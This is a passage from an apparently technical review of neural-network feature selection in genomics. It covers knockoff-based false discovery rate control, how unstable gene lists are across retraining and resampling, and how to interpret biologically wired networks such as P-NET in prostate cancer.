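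Lu and colleagues also gave DeepPINK a harder test on real data. They looked for HIV mutations that make the virus resistant to drugs, and checked the results against a list of mutations associated with treatment by drugs of the same class. For one drug, DeepPINK selected 18 mutations, all on the list. It matched or beat the original knockoff method for linear models in 9 of 13 comparisons. These results are encouraging because the knockoffs assumed normally distributed data, and mutations, which are either present or absent, are far from normally distributed.

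Their other application, to body-mass index, is less convincing. DeepPINK selected eight of 214 nutrients and eight of 87 groups of gut bacteria, using data from only 98 volunteers. With a target false discovery rate of 0.2, about three of the 16 could well be false. Lu and colleagues report that the literature supports all 16, but one of the papers they cite for dietary choline is a trial of injections into the fat under the skin, and a standard that loose would find support for almost any nutrient.

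### Alzheimer's disease

Multiplying the weights together works only for simple networks, and a million variants with their knockoffs would be too many inputs for a fully connected one. In *Deep neural networks with controlled variable selection*, Kassani, Lu and colleagues (2021) built a leaner network for genetic data, called HiDe-MK. They applied it to 11,662 variants from 10,797 people with Alzheimer's disease and 10,308 healthy controls. Each variant had five knockoffs, so the network had 69,972 genetic inputs.

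The first layer merges each variant and its five knockoffs into one unit. The next layer summarises each block of 1,800 neighbouring variants in eight numbers. A small ordinary network then combines these summaries with the person's sex and ten measures of ancestry to predict the disease. In a test with 1,000 variants, this design trained 40 times faster than a fully connected network, which ran out of memory on the full dataset. The importance score of a variant or knockoff is the size of its average gradient across all the people.

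For comparison, Kassani and colleagues ran a lasso on the same data, but with only one knockoff per variant. The last two rows of the table follow from the threshold rules above.

| | HiDe-MK, five knockoffs | Lasso, one knockoff |
|---|---|---|
| Variants selected at FDR 0.20 | 72 | 7 |
| Variants selected at FDR 0.10 | 44 | 0 |
| Shortest possible list at FDR 0.20 | 1 | 5 |
| Shortest possible list at FDR 0.10 | 2 | 10 |

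The lasso's list at a target of 0.20 had seven variants, and a stricter target cannot lengthen it. With a single knockoff, a list at 0.10 needs at least ten, so the lasso's result had to be zero. The large difference at 0.10 therefore does not show how well the lasso performs. With five knockoffs, the lasso might have kept some or all of the seven at 0.10, and might have found more at 0.20 as well. Kassani and colleagues do not report that comparison, so the gain from the network itself is unknown.

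Their simulations have the same weakness. Only four variants in each simulated region affected the trait. With one knockoff, any list at a target of 0.05 must contain at least 20 variants, so at least 16 are false. Even at a target of 0.20, it must contain at least five. The methods with five knockoffs were not limited in this way. A version of the network without the blocks of neighbours did about as well as HiDe-MK. The simulated effects were also nonlinear, which favours a network. HiDe-MK's AUROC for predicting who had the simulated disease was only about 0.01 higher than the lasso's.

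On the real data, the network also benefited from earlier searches. Kassani and colleagues gave it only the variants within windows of 5,000 DNA letters, rather than the whole genome. The windows were centred on 78 variants from earlier GWAS and 394 from their own analysis of 388,051 people in the UK Biobank, which used a simpler knockoff method that tests associations without a network. Narrowing the search in one group of people and confirming the results in another is good practice, but much of the credit for the 72 variants belongs to the earlier searches.

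Fifty of the 72 variants lie within about 93,000 DNA letters of each other on chromosome 19, around APOE, the best-known risk gene for Alzheimer's disease. They include the two variants that define the common forms of the gene. It seems unlikely that dozens of neighbours each add separate information, and many are probably stand-ins for those two. The other 22 variants come from about a dozen regions. An FDR of 20% allows for about 14 false entries among the 72, but it doesn't guarantee that they are spread evenly, so all of them could be among the 22.

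Candès and colleagues warn that the stated rate can be badly misleading if an analyst controls the FDR for variants but readers count regions. One strong region can fill most of the list with correct entries and leave room for many errors elsewhere. Several of the other regions, such as those around BIN1 and PICALM, already had support from earlier studies, so readers have more reason to trust them than the 20% figure alone would give.

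### Ten trainings instead of one

Kassani and colleagues also trained HiDe-MK ten times on the same data, with the same knockoffs and settings. The prediction error was practically the same, but the importance scores from different runs had correlations below 0.60, and the selected variants changed too. They therefore took the median of each score over ten runs and applied the threshold rule to the medians, which produced the 72 variants. When they repeated the ten-run procedure, the correlations between the sets of medians were above 0.85.

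Combining runs in this way preserves the guarantee, unlike taking a vote among lists from separate knockoff draws. All ten runs use the same knockoffs, and the median is calculated the same way for an original and its copies, so a null variant still has no advantage over its copies. The analyst applies the threshold only once, after combining the runs.

Liao, Shi and Xie (2026), in *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks*, instead apply the threshold after every training run and keep the features that at least half the runs selected. They also score importance differently, by finding the largest penalty at which each weight is still nonzero and adding up these values over all the weights that leave a feature. One version multiplies this sum by a measure of the feature's influence based on the weights of every layer. In one simulation with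 skewed features and a target FDR of 0.1, a single run of that version had an FDR of 0.22 and a power of 0.11. Voting over ten runs lowered the FDR to 0.00 and raised the power to 0.42.

These improvements are useful, but no proof supports them. Liao and colleagues leave out the added 1 in the threshold rule. They also generate their knockoffs with an older method that is guaranteed only for linear models. That method needs at least twice as many samples as features, so a study of 20,000 genes would need at least 40,000 patients. In further simulations with strongly skewed features, the FDR exceeded the target, and they state that they do not guarantee exact control for every distribution.

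### A proof without knockoffs

Sawaya (2025), in *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection*, does without synthetic copies. The method splits the patients at random into two halves and trains a separate network on each. For every feature, it adds up the gradient over the patients in each half, which gives two totals, ξⱼ₁ and ξⱼ₂. One version of the statistic is

Mⱼ = sign(ξⱼ₁ξⱼ₂) × min(|ξⱼ₁|, |ξⱼ₂|)

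If a feature matters, both networks should show it moving the outcome in the same direction, and Mⱼ will be large and positive. If it does not matter, the directions are as likely to differ as to match, so Mⱼ is as likely to be negative as positive. Negative values replace the losses to knockoffs counted in the earlier rule, and the analyst sets the threshold in much the same way, but without adding 1.

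Sawaya proves that the gradient total of a null feature, suitably scaled, approaches a normal distribution centred on zero as the number of features grows. Under further assumptions, the FDR therefore ends up at or below the target. The result holds for any number of patients and for almost any network whose first layer is fully connected. It does not require training to have found the best possible weights, which nobody can check for a deep network.

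The assumptions, however, rule out most genetic data:

- The outcome depends on the features only through a few weighted sums. Apart from those sums, rotating the features must not change their distribution. Independent, normally distributed features with equal variances meet this condition. Genotypes of 0, 1 or 2 do not, and neither do features with certain kinds of correlation.
- The relevant features must make up a fixed share of all the features, however many there are. The theorem does not cover a disease in which a few hundred of a million variants matter.
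- The number of training steps must be fixed in advance. Stopping when the error on held-out patients is lowest, as many researchers do, would need a separate proof.

The condition on the ranking is also demanding. At a target of 0.1, more than 82% of the features in some top portion of the ranking must be relevant, even if the two networks almost always agree about the relevant ones. The theorem therefore guarantees a limit on irrelevant selections only if the network is already good at finding relevant features.

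The theorem does not guarantee power, and halving the data reduces it. Sawaya simulated 500 normally distributed features, half of them relevant, with a target FDR of 0.1. The table shows the share of relevant features each method found. The first three columns of results are for the new method with different kinds of network. DeepLINK is a knockoff method that uses a network to model how the features vary together.

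| Samples | Fully connected | Convolutional | Recurrent | DeepLINK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

The FDR stayed near or below the target throughout. With as many samples as features, though, all the methods in the table missed nearly every relevant feature, and most gene expression studies have far fewer samples than features. The gradient totals are also sums of positive and negative values, which can cancel to zero for a gene whose high and low activity both raise the risk.

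### Estimating the error rate with a network

The T-Rex selector, short for "terminating-random experiments", is a faster alternative to knockoffs for linear models. It adds columns of random noise, called dummies, to the data. An algorithm adds features to the model one at a time, most promising first, and stops once a set number of dummies have entered. The selector repeats this with fresh dummies, typically 20 times, and keeps the features that entered in more than a chosen share of the runs. A formula estimates the share of false features from how often each feature entered, and the selector picks the settings that keep the most features while holding this estimate within the target. The formula is conservative, which makes it possible to guarantee control of the false discovery rate.

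Vilella, Machkour and colleagues (2026), in *Learning False Discovery Rate Control via Model-Based Neural Networks*, replace the formula with a small network. They trained it on 1.4 million artificial datasets in which they knew the true features, to estimate the error more closely. They gave up the formal guarantee in the hope of selecting more features. They tested the network on simulated genetic studies with 300 people and about 520 variants, ten of which caused the disease. At a target FDR of 20%, it found 17.3% of the causal variants on average, with an FDR of 20.8%, while the original method found 14.9%, with an FDR of 15.2%.

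That is a gain of about a quarter of a variant per study. A laboratory seems to have little reason to give up a proof for so small a gain, although the gain could be larger in other settings. The network only estimates the error rate, and the selection still relies on a linear model, so the change does not help detect genes that matter only in combination. The share of false features in a single list can also differ widely from the average. Even with the original selector, that share had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points across simulated studies.

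### What the error rate covers

Classical statistics assumes a model of how the outcome depends on the features. Knockoffs instead require the joint distribution of the features, which Candès and colleagues describe as shifting the burden of knowledge. This is often a good trade in genetics, because many people outside any one study have been genotyped and geneticists understand inheritance far better than they understand most diseases. The benefit is less clear for gene expression, because describing how 20,000 genes vary together takes about 200 million correlations, even if the distribution is normal, and a study with 300 patients cannot estimate them well.

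If the model of the features is wrong, a null feature may have more than a 50% chance of beating its knockoff. If it wins 60% of the time, there are 1.5 false features above the threshold for every one below its negative, so a list with a stated FDR of 20% has an actual FDR of about 30%. An analyst could not see this in the output, but can check for it by simulating outcomes from the real features, so that the relevant ones are known, and counting the false discoveries.

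Even with perfect knockoffs, the guarantee covers association given the other measured features, not causation. If the causal variant is missing from the data, its neighbours carry information that no other feature supplies, and selecting them counts as correct. If a gene's activity changes because of the disease, the gene may be a true discovery but useless as a drug target. If the hospital processed the patients' samples in one batch and the controls' in another, genes sensitive to handling also count as true discoveries. Kassani and colleagues call their variants "putative causal", and "putative" is an important qualification.

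The guarantee also applies only to the population that supplied the data, and Kassani and colleagues included only people of European ancestry. A selected variant that stands in for an unmeasured cause in Europeans may track that cause poorly or not at all in populations that inherit different stretches of DNA together. The 20% figure would still be correct for the original study, but it couldn't be used to estimate how many of the 72 variants matter in Nigeria or Japan.

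## Why retraining changes the selected features

When Kassani and colleagues retrained HiDe-MK on the same data, its importance scores had correlations below 0.60 between runs, although the prediction error barely changed. Readers can't tell from a single run's gene list how the list would change with retraining or with a different group of patients.

### Random starting weights

The lasso minimises a convex function, which roughly means that its error surface has a single valley. Any correct program reaches the bottom, so two analysts with the same data and the same λ get the same list of features, barring exact ties. A deep network's error surface has many valleys, and training moves downhill from random starting weights, so a different start can lead to different final weights that predict about as well. Training also varies because dropout switches off random units and patients are grouped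 into batches at random. *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics* separates this variation from the effects of an analyst's deliberate choices, such as the size of each layer.

*Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* tested P-NET, a prostate cancer network whose connections follow known biological pathways. The researchers retrained the network 50 times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. The importance scores differed even between networks with similar accuracy. The original publication reported scores from one seed, but those from the other 50 are equally plausible because the seed has no biological meaning. *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* also found low reproducibility in networks wired according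 to biology, when several routes could perform the same function.

*Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models* (2022) found that the selected features varied considerably even within one training run, between epochs, or passes through the training data. Analysts usually keep the network from the epoch with the lowest validation error, but that epoch did not necessarily give the best selection.

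### Genes that carry the same information

Suppose two genes always have the same activity, so x₁ = x₂. A unit in the first layer then receives

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)x₁

When two genes have identical values in every patient, only the sum of their weights affects the prediction. If the best sum is 1, weights of 1 and 0 work exactly as well as 0 and 1, 0.5 and 0.5, or 5 and −4. Adding patients would not determine the individual weights unless the two genes differed in some of the new patients.

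When two genes have the same value in every sample, the starting weights determine which gene looks more important after ordinary gradient descent. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to its gene's value, so both weights change by the same amount and the difference between them stays constant. If they start at 0.3 and −0.1 and their sum has to reach 1, each gains 0.4 and they end at 0.7 and 0.3. If another seed swaps the starting weights, the final weights are swapped too. The unit computes the same thing in both cases, but a gradient-based score would put a different gene first.

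Real genes are rarely identical, so it helps to split the unit's input into two parts:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂)/2 + (w₁ − w₂)(x₁ − x₂)/2

All the evidence about which of two correlated genes matters is in the difference between their values, x₁ − x₂. If the genes are on a common scale and have a correlation of 0.99, the variance of that difference is only a fiftieth of the variance of either gene. Measurement noise or a few unusual patients can easily outweigh the difference.

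The lasso's penalty does not determine how weight is split between the two genes, because |w₁| + |w₂| is the same for weights of 1 and 0 as for 0.5 and 0.5. The elastic net, a variant of the lasso, also penalizes the squared weights, which sum to 1 for the uneven split and 0.5 for the even one. It therefore tends to keep both genes, which makes the list of selected genes more stable but longer.

With thousands of correlated genes, near-ties like this are common. They help explain why, as Rudin argued, a dataset often allows many models with about the same accuracy. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

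### A different group of patients

Gene lists were unstable before researchers used deep networks to produce them. By 2005, several teams had published lists of genes whose activity in breast tumours predicted patients' outcomes, but the lists had little in common. One list of 456 genes and another of 231 shared only 17. The teams had studied different patients with different equipment and statistics, so it was unclear which of these differences caused the small overlap.

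Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues, in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, avoided those differences by reanalysing a single dataset of 96 patients and 5,852 genes with a single method. The method kept the 70 genes most strongly correlated with staying free of metastases for five years. They applied it to many random groups of 77 patients. Any two groups had at least 58 patients in common, yet their lists shared only 33.7 of the 70 genes on average. When they drew the 77 with replacement, to imitate separate groups of patients, the overlap fell to 12.2 genes. Each of these draws contained about 53 different people, and any two draws had about 30 people in common, so lists from completely separate groups would probably overlap even less.

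The selected features change because of sampling error. A correlation measured in n patients has a standard error of roughly 1/√(n − 3), or about 0.12 for 77 patients. The 1,234 genes associated at an FDR of 10% had correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, so close together that an error of 0.1 can move a gene hundreds of places in the ranking. Even genes ranked around 1,000th had some chance of reaching the top 70 in another sample.

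Ein-Dor and colleagues found seven groups of 70 lower-ranked genes, one of them ranked 701st to 770th, that predicted as well as the top 70. The test set had only 19 patients, so this comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. But at least one lower-ranked group also matched the top 70 in more than 70% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

In *Prediction of cancer outcome with microarrays*, Michiels, Koscielny and Hill (2005) repeatedly resampled the patients in the seven largest published studies that used gene activity to predict cancer outcomes. The lists of selected genes varied greatly from sample to sample. In five of the seven studies, the predictions were also no better than chance, which is a more serious problem than having to choose between equally good lists.

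Larger samples help, but slowly, because quadrupling the number of patients only halves the sampling error. In 2006, Ein-Dor and others estimated that it would take thousands of patients to produce a list sharing at least half its genes with the true top list. In *Are Thousands of Samples Really Needed to Generate Robust Gene-List*, Jacobovic (2017) objects that the estimate relies on assumptions that conflict with other common ones, such as that the data are normally distributed. In his simulation, the check meant to validate the estimate's assumptions missed severe violations, so the estimate may be too high.

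However, an analysis of real patients gave a similar figure. *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy* pooled 1,418 breast cancer samples from eight datasets and concluded that a 50% overlap between two gene lists might take thousands of samples, although 200 to 300 were enough for predictions from two lists to match for 90% to 95% of patients. A sample large enough to predict outcomes may therefore be far too small to produce a stable list of genes.

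### Measuring the overlap

The Jaccard index of two feature lists is the number of features on both divided by the number on at least one. Two 50-gene lists that share 17 genes contain 83 different genes, so their index is 17/83, or 0.20. This overlap is far above chance, since two random 50-gene lists from 20,000 genes would share only 50 × 50/20,000, or about 0.1 genes on average.

Chance matters more for long lists. The Kuncheva index corrects for it. For two lists of k features each, chosen from N features, with s in common, it is

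K = (s − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

It is 1 for identical lists and averages 0 for random ones. The table shows both indices for random lists and for the average overlaps that Ein-Dor and colleagues found.

| Pair of lists | Shared genes | Jaccard | Kuncheva |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 20,000 genes, random | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 50 of 20,000 genes, 17 shared | 17 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 5,000 of 20,000 genes, random | 1,250 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
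| Breast cancer, overlapping groups | 33.7 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Breast cancer, drawn with replacement | 12.2 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Both indices ignore the order of the features. Rank-biased overlap takes it into account and gives the top of the list more weight:

RBO = (1 − a) × Σ_d a^(d−1) × A_d

A_d is the share of the top d features that the two rankings have in common, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly the weight falls down the ranking. With a at 0.9, swapping the first two genes in one of two identical rankings lowers the score from 1 to 0.9, while swapping the ninth and tenth lowers it by only about 0.005. This weighting suits a laboratory that will test the genes from the top down.

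A stability score also depends on how much the data changed between runs. *A Stability-Oriented Biomarker Selection Framework* notes that this amount differs so much between studies that their scores often cannot be compared. Its own tests used ten-fold cross-validation, which leaves out a different tenth of the samples each time. Any two training sets therefore share eight-ninths of their samples, so a high score is weak evidence that another hospital would find the same features.

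### Two breast cancer comparisons

In *Revisiting AI Interpretability in Precision Oncology*, Oka and Takefuji (2026) compared seven ways of ranking 1,936 molecular features in 705 breast cancer patients, 94 of whom had died. The data came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of tumour data. For each method, they removed the top-ranked feature, ran the method again and checked whether the next 19 features kept exactly the same order. The order changed with five methods, including linear regression, the lasso and random forests, and stayed the same only when features were ranked by their variance or their correlation with survival.

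Those two methods could not have failed the test, as Oka and Takefuji acknowledge, because they score each feature independently of the others. The variance ranking doesn't use the outcome either, so shuffling the survival records would not change its list. A good model, however, can fail the test by behaving sensibly, since if the removed gene has a near copy, the model should rely more on the copy once the original is gone.

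Oka and Takefuji got the best predictions when they trained a random forest on the 20 features with the highest variance. That model identified 22.6% of the patients who died, compared with 20.4% for one trained on features chosen by a random forest, a difference of only about two patients. The study included no deep networks, and its main test did not resample the patients, so it does not show which ranking would hold up best in another group.

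Mishra, Xia and George (2026) tested a neural network method, wsBNN, in *A weight-sharing Bayesian neural network for consistent feature selection*. In wsBNN, all the weights leading from one gene share a single switch. When the switch is off, all of those weights are zero, so the network includes or excludes the gene as a whole. Training estimates the probability that each switch is on. They ran wsBNN, stochastic gates and a random forest ten times each on 461 TCGA breast tumours, to distinguish three tumour subtypes using 1,519 genes. The table shows how many of each method's ten runs selected each of several known cancer genes. The last row is an accuracy score from 0 to 1 for a random forest trained on each method's top 30 genes.

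| Gene | wsBNN | Stochastic gates | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HORMAD1 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| ROPN1 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| AGR3 | 5 | 0 | 8 |
| ESR1 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| NMU | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| F1 score | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.89 |

None of the cancer genes that Mishra and colleagues list appeared in more than three of the ten runs with stochastic gates. wsBNN was more consistent, but its genes predicted the subtype less well. It also selected ESR1 in only two runs, even though doctors routinely test breast cancers for the oestrogen receptor this gene encodes. The random forest was about as consistent as wsBNN and its genes predicted better, so these results give little reason to prefer either network. The published list includes only known cancer genes, so it leaves out any other gene that a method selected repeatedly.

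### Averaging over many runs

The simplest remedy is to train several networks and average their importance scores. If the scores from two runs have a correlation of r, and the random part of each run is independent, the averages of two separate sets of M runs have a correlation of

M × r / (1 + (M − 1) × r)

If r is 0.5 and each set has ten runs, the result is 5/5.5, or about 0.91. Taking medians over ten runs similarly made HiDe-MK's scores more consistent.

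*Ensembling improves stability and power of feature selection for deep learning models* combines importance scores from many good networks with different settings and at different epochs. This consistently found more of the relevant features than using the single best network. *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking* (2022) instead averages the weights of several shallow networks and computes importance scores from the resulting network. The stated reason is that a vote among separate rankings can leave features tied.

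Averaging over seeds reduces only the randomness of training. If all ten networks learn from the same 77 patients, they share the sampling error that Ein-Dor and colleagues measured. Averaging can also miss interchangeable genes. Two identical genes each get about half the importance score, so both may fall below the cut-off even though the information they carry is important. Summing the scores of closely correlated features before ranking them, as Jha and colleagues did for splicing, avoids this.

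### Stability selection and Stabl

Stability selection addresses sampling error by repeating the selection on random subsets of the patients, usually half of them at a time. In the standard version, the analyst fits a lasso to each of B subsets with a range of penalties λ. The selection frequency of feature j is

fⱼ = max over λ of (number of subsets in which feature j has a nonzero coefficient) / B

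and the analyst keeps the features whose frequency exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. Halving an already small study makes each fit noisier. Interchangeable genes are a problem here too, because if the lasso picks each of them half the time, a threshold of 60% excludes both.

The choice of threshold can determine whether stability selection finds any features at all. In *Discovery of sparse, reliable omic biomarkers with Stabl*, Hédou, Marić and colleagues (2024) used the method to predict how severe a patient's COVID-19 would be from 1,463 blood proteins. The AUROC was 0.85 with a threshold of 30%, but with a threshold of 50% the method selected no proteins and the AUROC was 0.49, about the level of chance.

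Their own method, Stabl, chooses the threshold by adding artificial features that have nothing to do with the outcome. These are either knockoffs or shuffled copies of the real features. Stabl runs stability selection on the real and artificial features together, then finds the threshold t that minimises

(1 + number of artificial features with fⱼ ≥ t) / (number of real features with fⱼ ≥ t)

Suppose that 20 real and four artificial features reach a threshold of 40%. The ratio is 5/20, or 0.25. At 50%, 15 real features and one artificial one remain, and the ratio falls to 2/15, or 0.13. At 70%, six real features and no artificial ones remain, and the ratio rises to 1/6, or 0.17. Stabl would choose the 50% threshold, where the ratio is lowest, and keep the 15 real features.

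This is nearly the same ratio as in the knockoff rule, but the analyst does not set a target error rate in advance. That is convenient, but the usual proof of FDR control no longer applies. Hédou and colleagues prove a weaker bound, which assumes that the artificial features behave just like the real features unrelated to the outcome. In their simulations, the minimised ratio was consistently higher than the true FDR, making it a conservative estimate.

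Across five clinical studies with 1,400 to 35,000 features each, Stabl selected between four and 34 features and predicted about as well as the methods it builds on. One study used blood taken before surgery to predict which patients would develop an infection afterwards. In 93 patients, Stabl selected 21 proteins and four immune-cell measurements, a list short enough for a laboratory to follow up, with an AUROC of 0.82. But nobody knows the true features in these studies, so short lists and good predictions don't establish that Stabl selected the right ones. Hédou and colleagues also acknowledge that Stabl can be too conservative, leaving out relevant features that the prediction does not need. Stabl also relies on linear models, so it is likely to miss genes that matter only in combination.

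### Stable lists and correct lists

A method can make the same mistake every time it is trained. Mishra and colleagues also ran a simulation in which five features determined the outcome. One acted on its own, and the other four acted in two pairs, each only through the product of its two features. In all ten runs, stochastic gates ranked the same three of the five among its top ten features and missed both members of one pair. Mishra and colleagues call this inconsistent, but the method found the same relevant features in every run, so retraining the network would not have exposed the error.

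An unstable list can consist mostly of real findings. Ein-Dor and colleagues found 1,234 genes associated with the outcome at a false discovery rate of 10%. Two lists of 70 drawn at random from those genes would share only about four, even though about 63 genes on each list would be real associations. Low overlap is therefore to be expected when a disease affects far more genes than the list can hold.

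Different genes can also reflect the same biology. *Pathway analysis reveals functional convergence of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* compared the well-known 70-gene breast cancer list with one based on how cells respond to wounds. The lists shared only two genes, but 142 predefined gene sets were overrepresented in both, far more than expected by chance. *Pathway analysis of gene signatures predicting metastasis of node-negative primary breast cancer* deliberately uses this convergence. It derived 1,000 lists of 100 genes, each from a random group of 80 patients, and looked for the pathways their genes belong to.

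Retrained models are more likely to share pathways than individual genes, because a pathway can contain hundreds of genes and many predefined gene sets overlap. Shared pathways are useful to a biologist who wants to know which processes a disease disturbs, but a laboratory that can edit only one gene needs more than the pathway to choose which one.

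## Explaining a network to biologists and clinicians

Even a correct and stable gene list doesn't answer most of a biologist's questions. In 2021, a network trained on prostate tumours gave the gene MDM4 a high importance score, which means that the network's predictions depended on MDM4. A biologist would also want to know whether extra copies of the gene make the cancer worse, how, in which patients, and whether a drug that blocks the gene would help.

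Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, introduced the network, which they call P-NET. They calculated the importance of gene i as

|Σₛ Cᵢₛ|

where Cᵢₛ is the gene's DeepLIFT score in patient s, and the sum runs over the patients held out for testing. The absolute value removes the sign, so a gene that pushes predictions towards metastasis can get the same score as one that pushes them away from it. Like any pooled score, the sum also hides which patients are responsible. And because the score describes the network, it cannot show what a drug would do to a tumour.

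The main attempt to make such scores more useful is to wire the network according to known biology. Every unit in P-NET stands for a gene or a pathway, so a high score at least points to something a biologist recognises, whereas units in the middle layers of an ordinary network have no assigned biological meaning.

### P-NET, layer by layer

P-NET predicts whether a prostate cancer is a primary tumour, still at its original site, or a metastatic one that keeps growing despite hormone therapy.

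1. The inputs are three numbers per gene. They record whether the tumour has a mutation in the gene, many extra copies of it (amplification) or a deletion of it.
2. The first hidden layer has one unit per gene, more than 9,000 in all. Each unit receives only its own gene's three inputs.
3. The next five layers represent 3,007 pathways from Reactome, a public database of biological processes. A gene connects only to pathways it belongs to, and a narrow pathway connects only to the broader ones that contain it.
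4. The output is the probability that the cancer is metastatic.

From the gene layer upwards, each layer computes

y = tanh((M ∘ W)ᵀx + b)

where x is the output of the layer below, W holds the weights, b holds the constants, and tanh squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1. M is a mask with a 1 for every connection listed in Reactome and a 0 everywhere else. The symbol ∘ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry, so training cannot create a connection that Reactome lacks. This leaves about 71,000 weights, while a fully connected network with the same units would have more than 270 million.

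Each hidden layer in P-NET also makes its own prediction, and the network averages these predictions. The gene layer is one of these layers, so part of a gene's influence on the final prediction bypasses the pathways.

Elmarakeby and colleagues trained and tested P-NET on 1,013 tumours, 333 of them metastatic. It reached an AUROC of 0.93 and outperformed logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines. It also outperformed a fully connected network with the same number of weights, although the difference was statistically significant only when the training set had 500 tumours or fewer. On patients from two other studies, it correctly classified 73% of the primary tumours and 80% of the metastatic ones.

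### Following up MDM4

P-NET has separate inputs for each gene's mutation, amplification and deletion, so it can show which kind of change a gene's score comes from. The score for AR, the gene for the male hormone receptor, came mainly from amplification, while the score for TP53 came from mutation and the score for PTEN from deletion. This is more detail than an ordinary importance score gives, but it leaves most of a biologist's questions unanswered. Elmarakeby and colleagues looked beyond these scores to answer them for MDM4.

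| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Do extra copies make the cancer worse? | High amplification of MDM4 was more common in the metastatic tumours. In an earlier screen of 17,255 gene constructs, prostate cancer cells that overproduced MDM4 were more resistant to enzalutamide, a hormone-blocking drug. |
| How? | Earlier research had shown that MDM4 can block the protein made by TP53, which suppresses tumours. |
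| What happens without it? | Disabling MDM4 by gene editing reduced the viability of four prostate cancer cell lines by about 50–80% after 12 days. |
| In which patients? | A drug that blocks MDM4 worked better on cells with intact TP53 than on cells with mutated TP53. |

The gene editing was especially valuable because an amplified stretch of chromosome usually contains several genes. MDM4's neighbours would have had nearly the same amplification data, so the network could not easily have distinguished them from MDM4. Disabling MDM4 alone shows that the cells depend on it.

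The experiments are weaker as a test of P-NET. All four edited cell lines had intact TP53, and a biologist who knew that MDM4 blocks TP53 could have predicted the result without a network. The editing experiment compared MDM4 with a harmless control target but not with genes that P-NET scored low, so it does not show whether high-scoring genes pass such tests more often than others. The drug also blocks a related protein, MDM2, and this may explain some of its effect.

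### From variants to genes

Networks with named units are often called visible neural networks. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025) reviews 86 papers on them, more than half of them about cancer. An early example, DCell, predicts how yeast grows when pairs of genes interact. DrugCell extends it to human cancer cells and adds a drug's chemical structure to predict how the cells will respond.

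The same idea works for genetic variants. *Designing interpretable deep learning applications for functional genomics* (van Hilten, Katz and colleagues, 2024) describes networks in which each gene's unit receives only the variants related to that gene and passes its output to the gene's pathways. Connecting 500,000 variants to 20,000 genes takes 10 billion weights if every variant connects to every gene, but only 500,000 if each variant connects to one gene.

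Someone has to decide which gene each variant belongs to, though, and a mistake there makes the explanation wrong too. For example, a network that assigns each variant to the gene it lies in would attribute the effect of the obesity variants in FTO to FTO itself, however well it predicted weight, because its wiring doesn't link them to IRX3 and IRX5, the genes they act on.

### High scores without any signal

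Besides retraining P-NET 50 times, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) tested in *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* how much its scores depend on the connections between its units. A pathway unit that receives signals from 500 genes may score higher than one that receives signals from five, whatever the disease, because it has more inputs. *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data* had reported this problem in 2020 for a different network.

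The retraining alone gave reason for caution. For many units, the published score was typical of the 50 new ones, but in two of the layers the unit with the highest published score ranked only second in the retrained networks. Scores were much less consistent for DTox, a visible network for predicting toxicity. The correlation between the scores from two runs ranged from −0.98 to 0.98, so some pairs of runs gave almost opposite results.

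Esser-Skala and Fortelny then trained P-NET on two kinds of control data:

- **Perfect inputs.** They gave every metastatic tumour a mutation and an amplification in every gene, and every primary tumour none. All the genes were then equally informative, so differences between their scores had to come from the wiring.
- **Shuffled labels.** They kept the real tumours but labelled them primary or metastatic at random. The network could no longer predict anything, and its AUROC on the test tumours fell to about 0.5.

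In both cases, some units consistently scored much higher than others across the retrained networks. With shuffled labels, the scores were about as large as the real ones and correlated with them at 0.48. P-NET already lowers the scores of units with an extreme number of direct connections, but this was not enough, because the scores followed how many units could reach a given unit directly or indirectly.

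They therefore propose subtracting the control from the real result:

corrected score = average score with real labels − average score with shuffled labels

where both averages run over the retrained networks, after putting the scores on a common scale. AR and MDM4 kept positive scores. TP53, one of the top genes in the original publication, ended up below zero.

TP53 may still be relevant to prostate cancer, since earlier research had linked it to metastasis. The correction removes the score a gene would get even with shuffled labels, and a well-connected gene can also be important. A gene's mutation rate may also affect that score, because shuffling the labels leaves each gene's mutations in place. In *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, Miller, Roman and colleagues (2025) simulated a gene with no effect on the outcome and found that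 P-NET ranked it higher when it was mutated more often.

To check the correction, Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET to predict metastasis in four different cancers. The raw scores had correlations of 0.55 to 0.83 between cancers, which is suspiciously high for such different diseases. After the correction, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.47. This drop is consistent with the removal of a shared bias, but subtracting one noisy score from another would also lower the correlations. The controls still take little effort and are worth running. They reviewed 25 similar models and found only one published with repeated training runs, and only one with a comparison to shuffled labels.

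### When a low score means little

Miller and colleagues, who include several of P-NET's original developers, also found that a gene's rank depends heavily on what the researchers measured. P-NET originally used only changes that arise in the tumour. With those data, BRCA2 ranked 388th of 4,854 genes, although inherited BRCA2 mutations have a known link to metastatic prostate cancer. Adding inherited variants raised BRCA2 to 78th but did not improve the predictions, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have seen no reason to add them.

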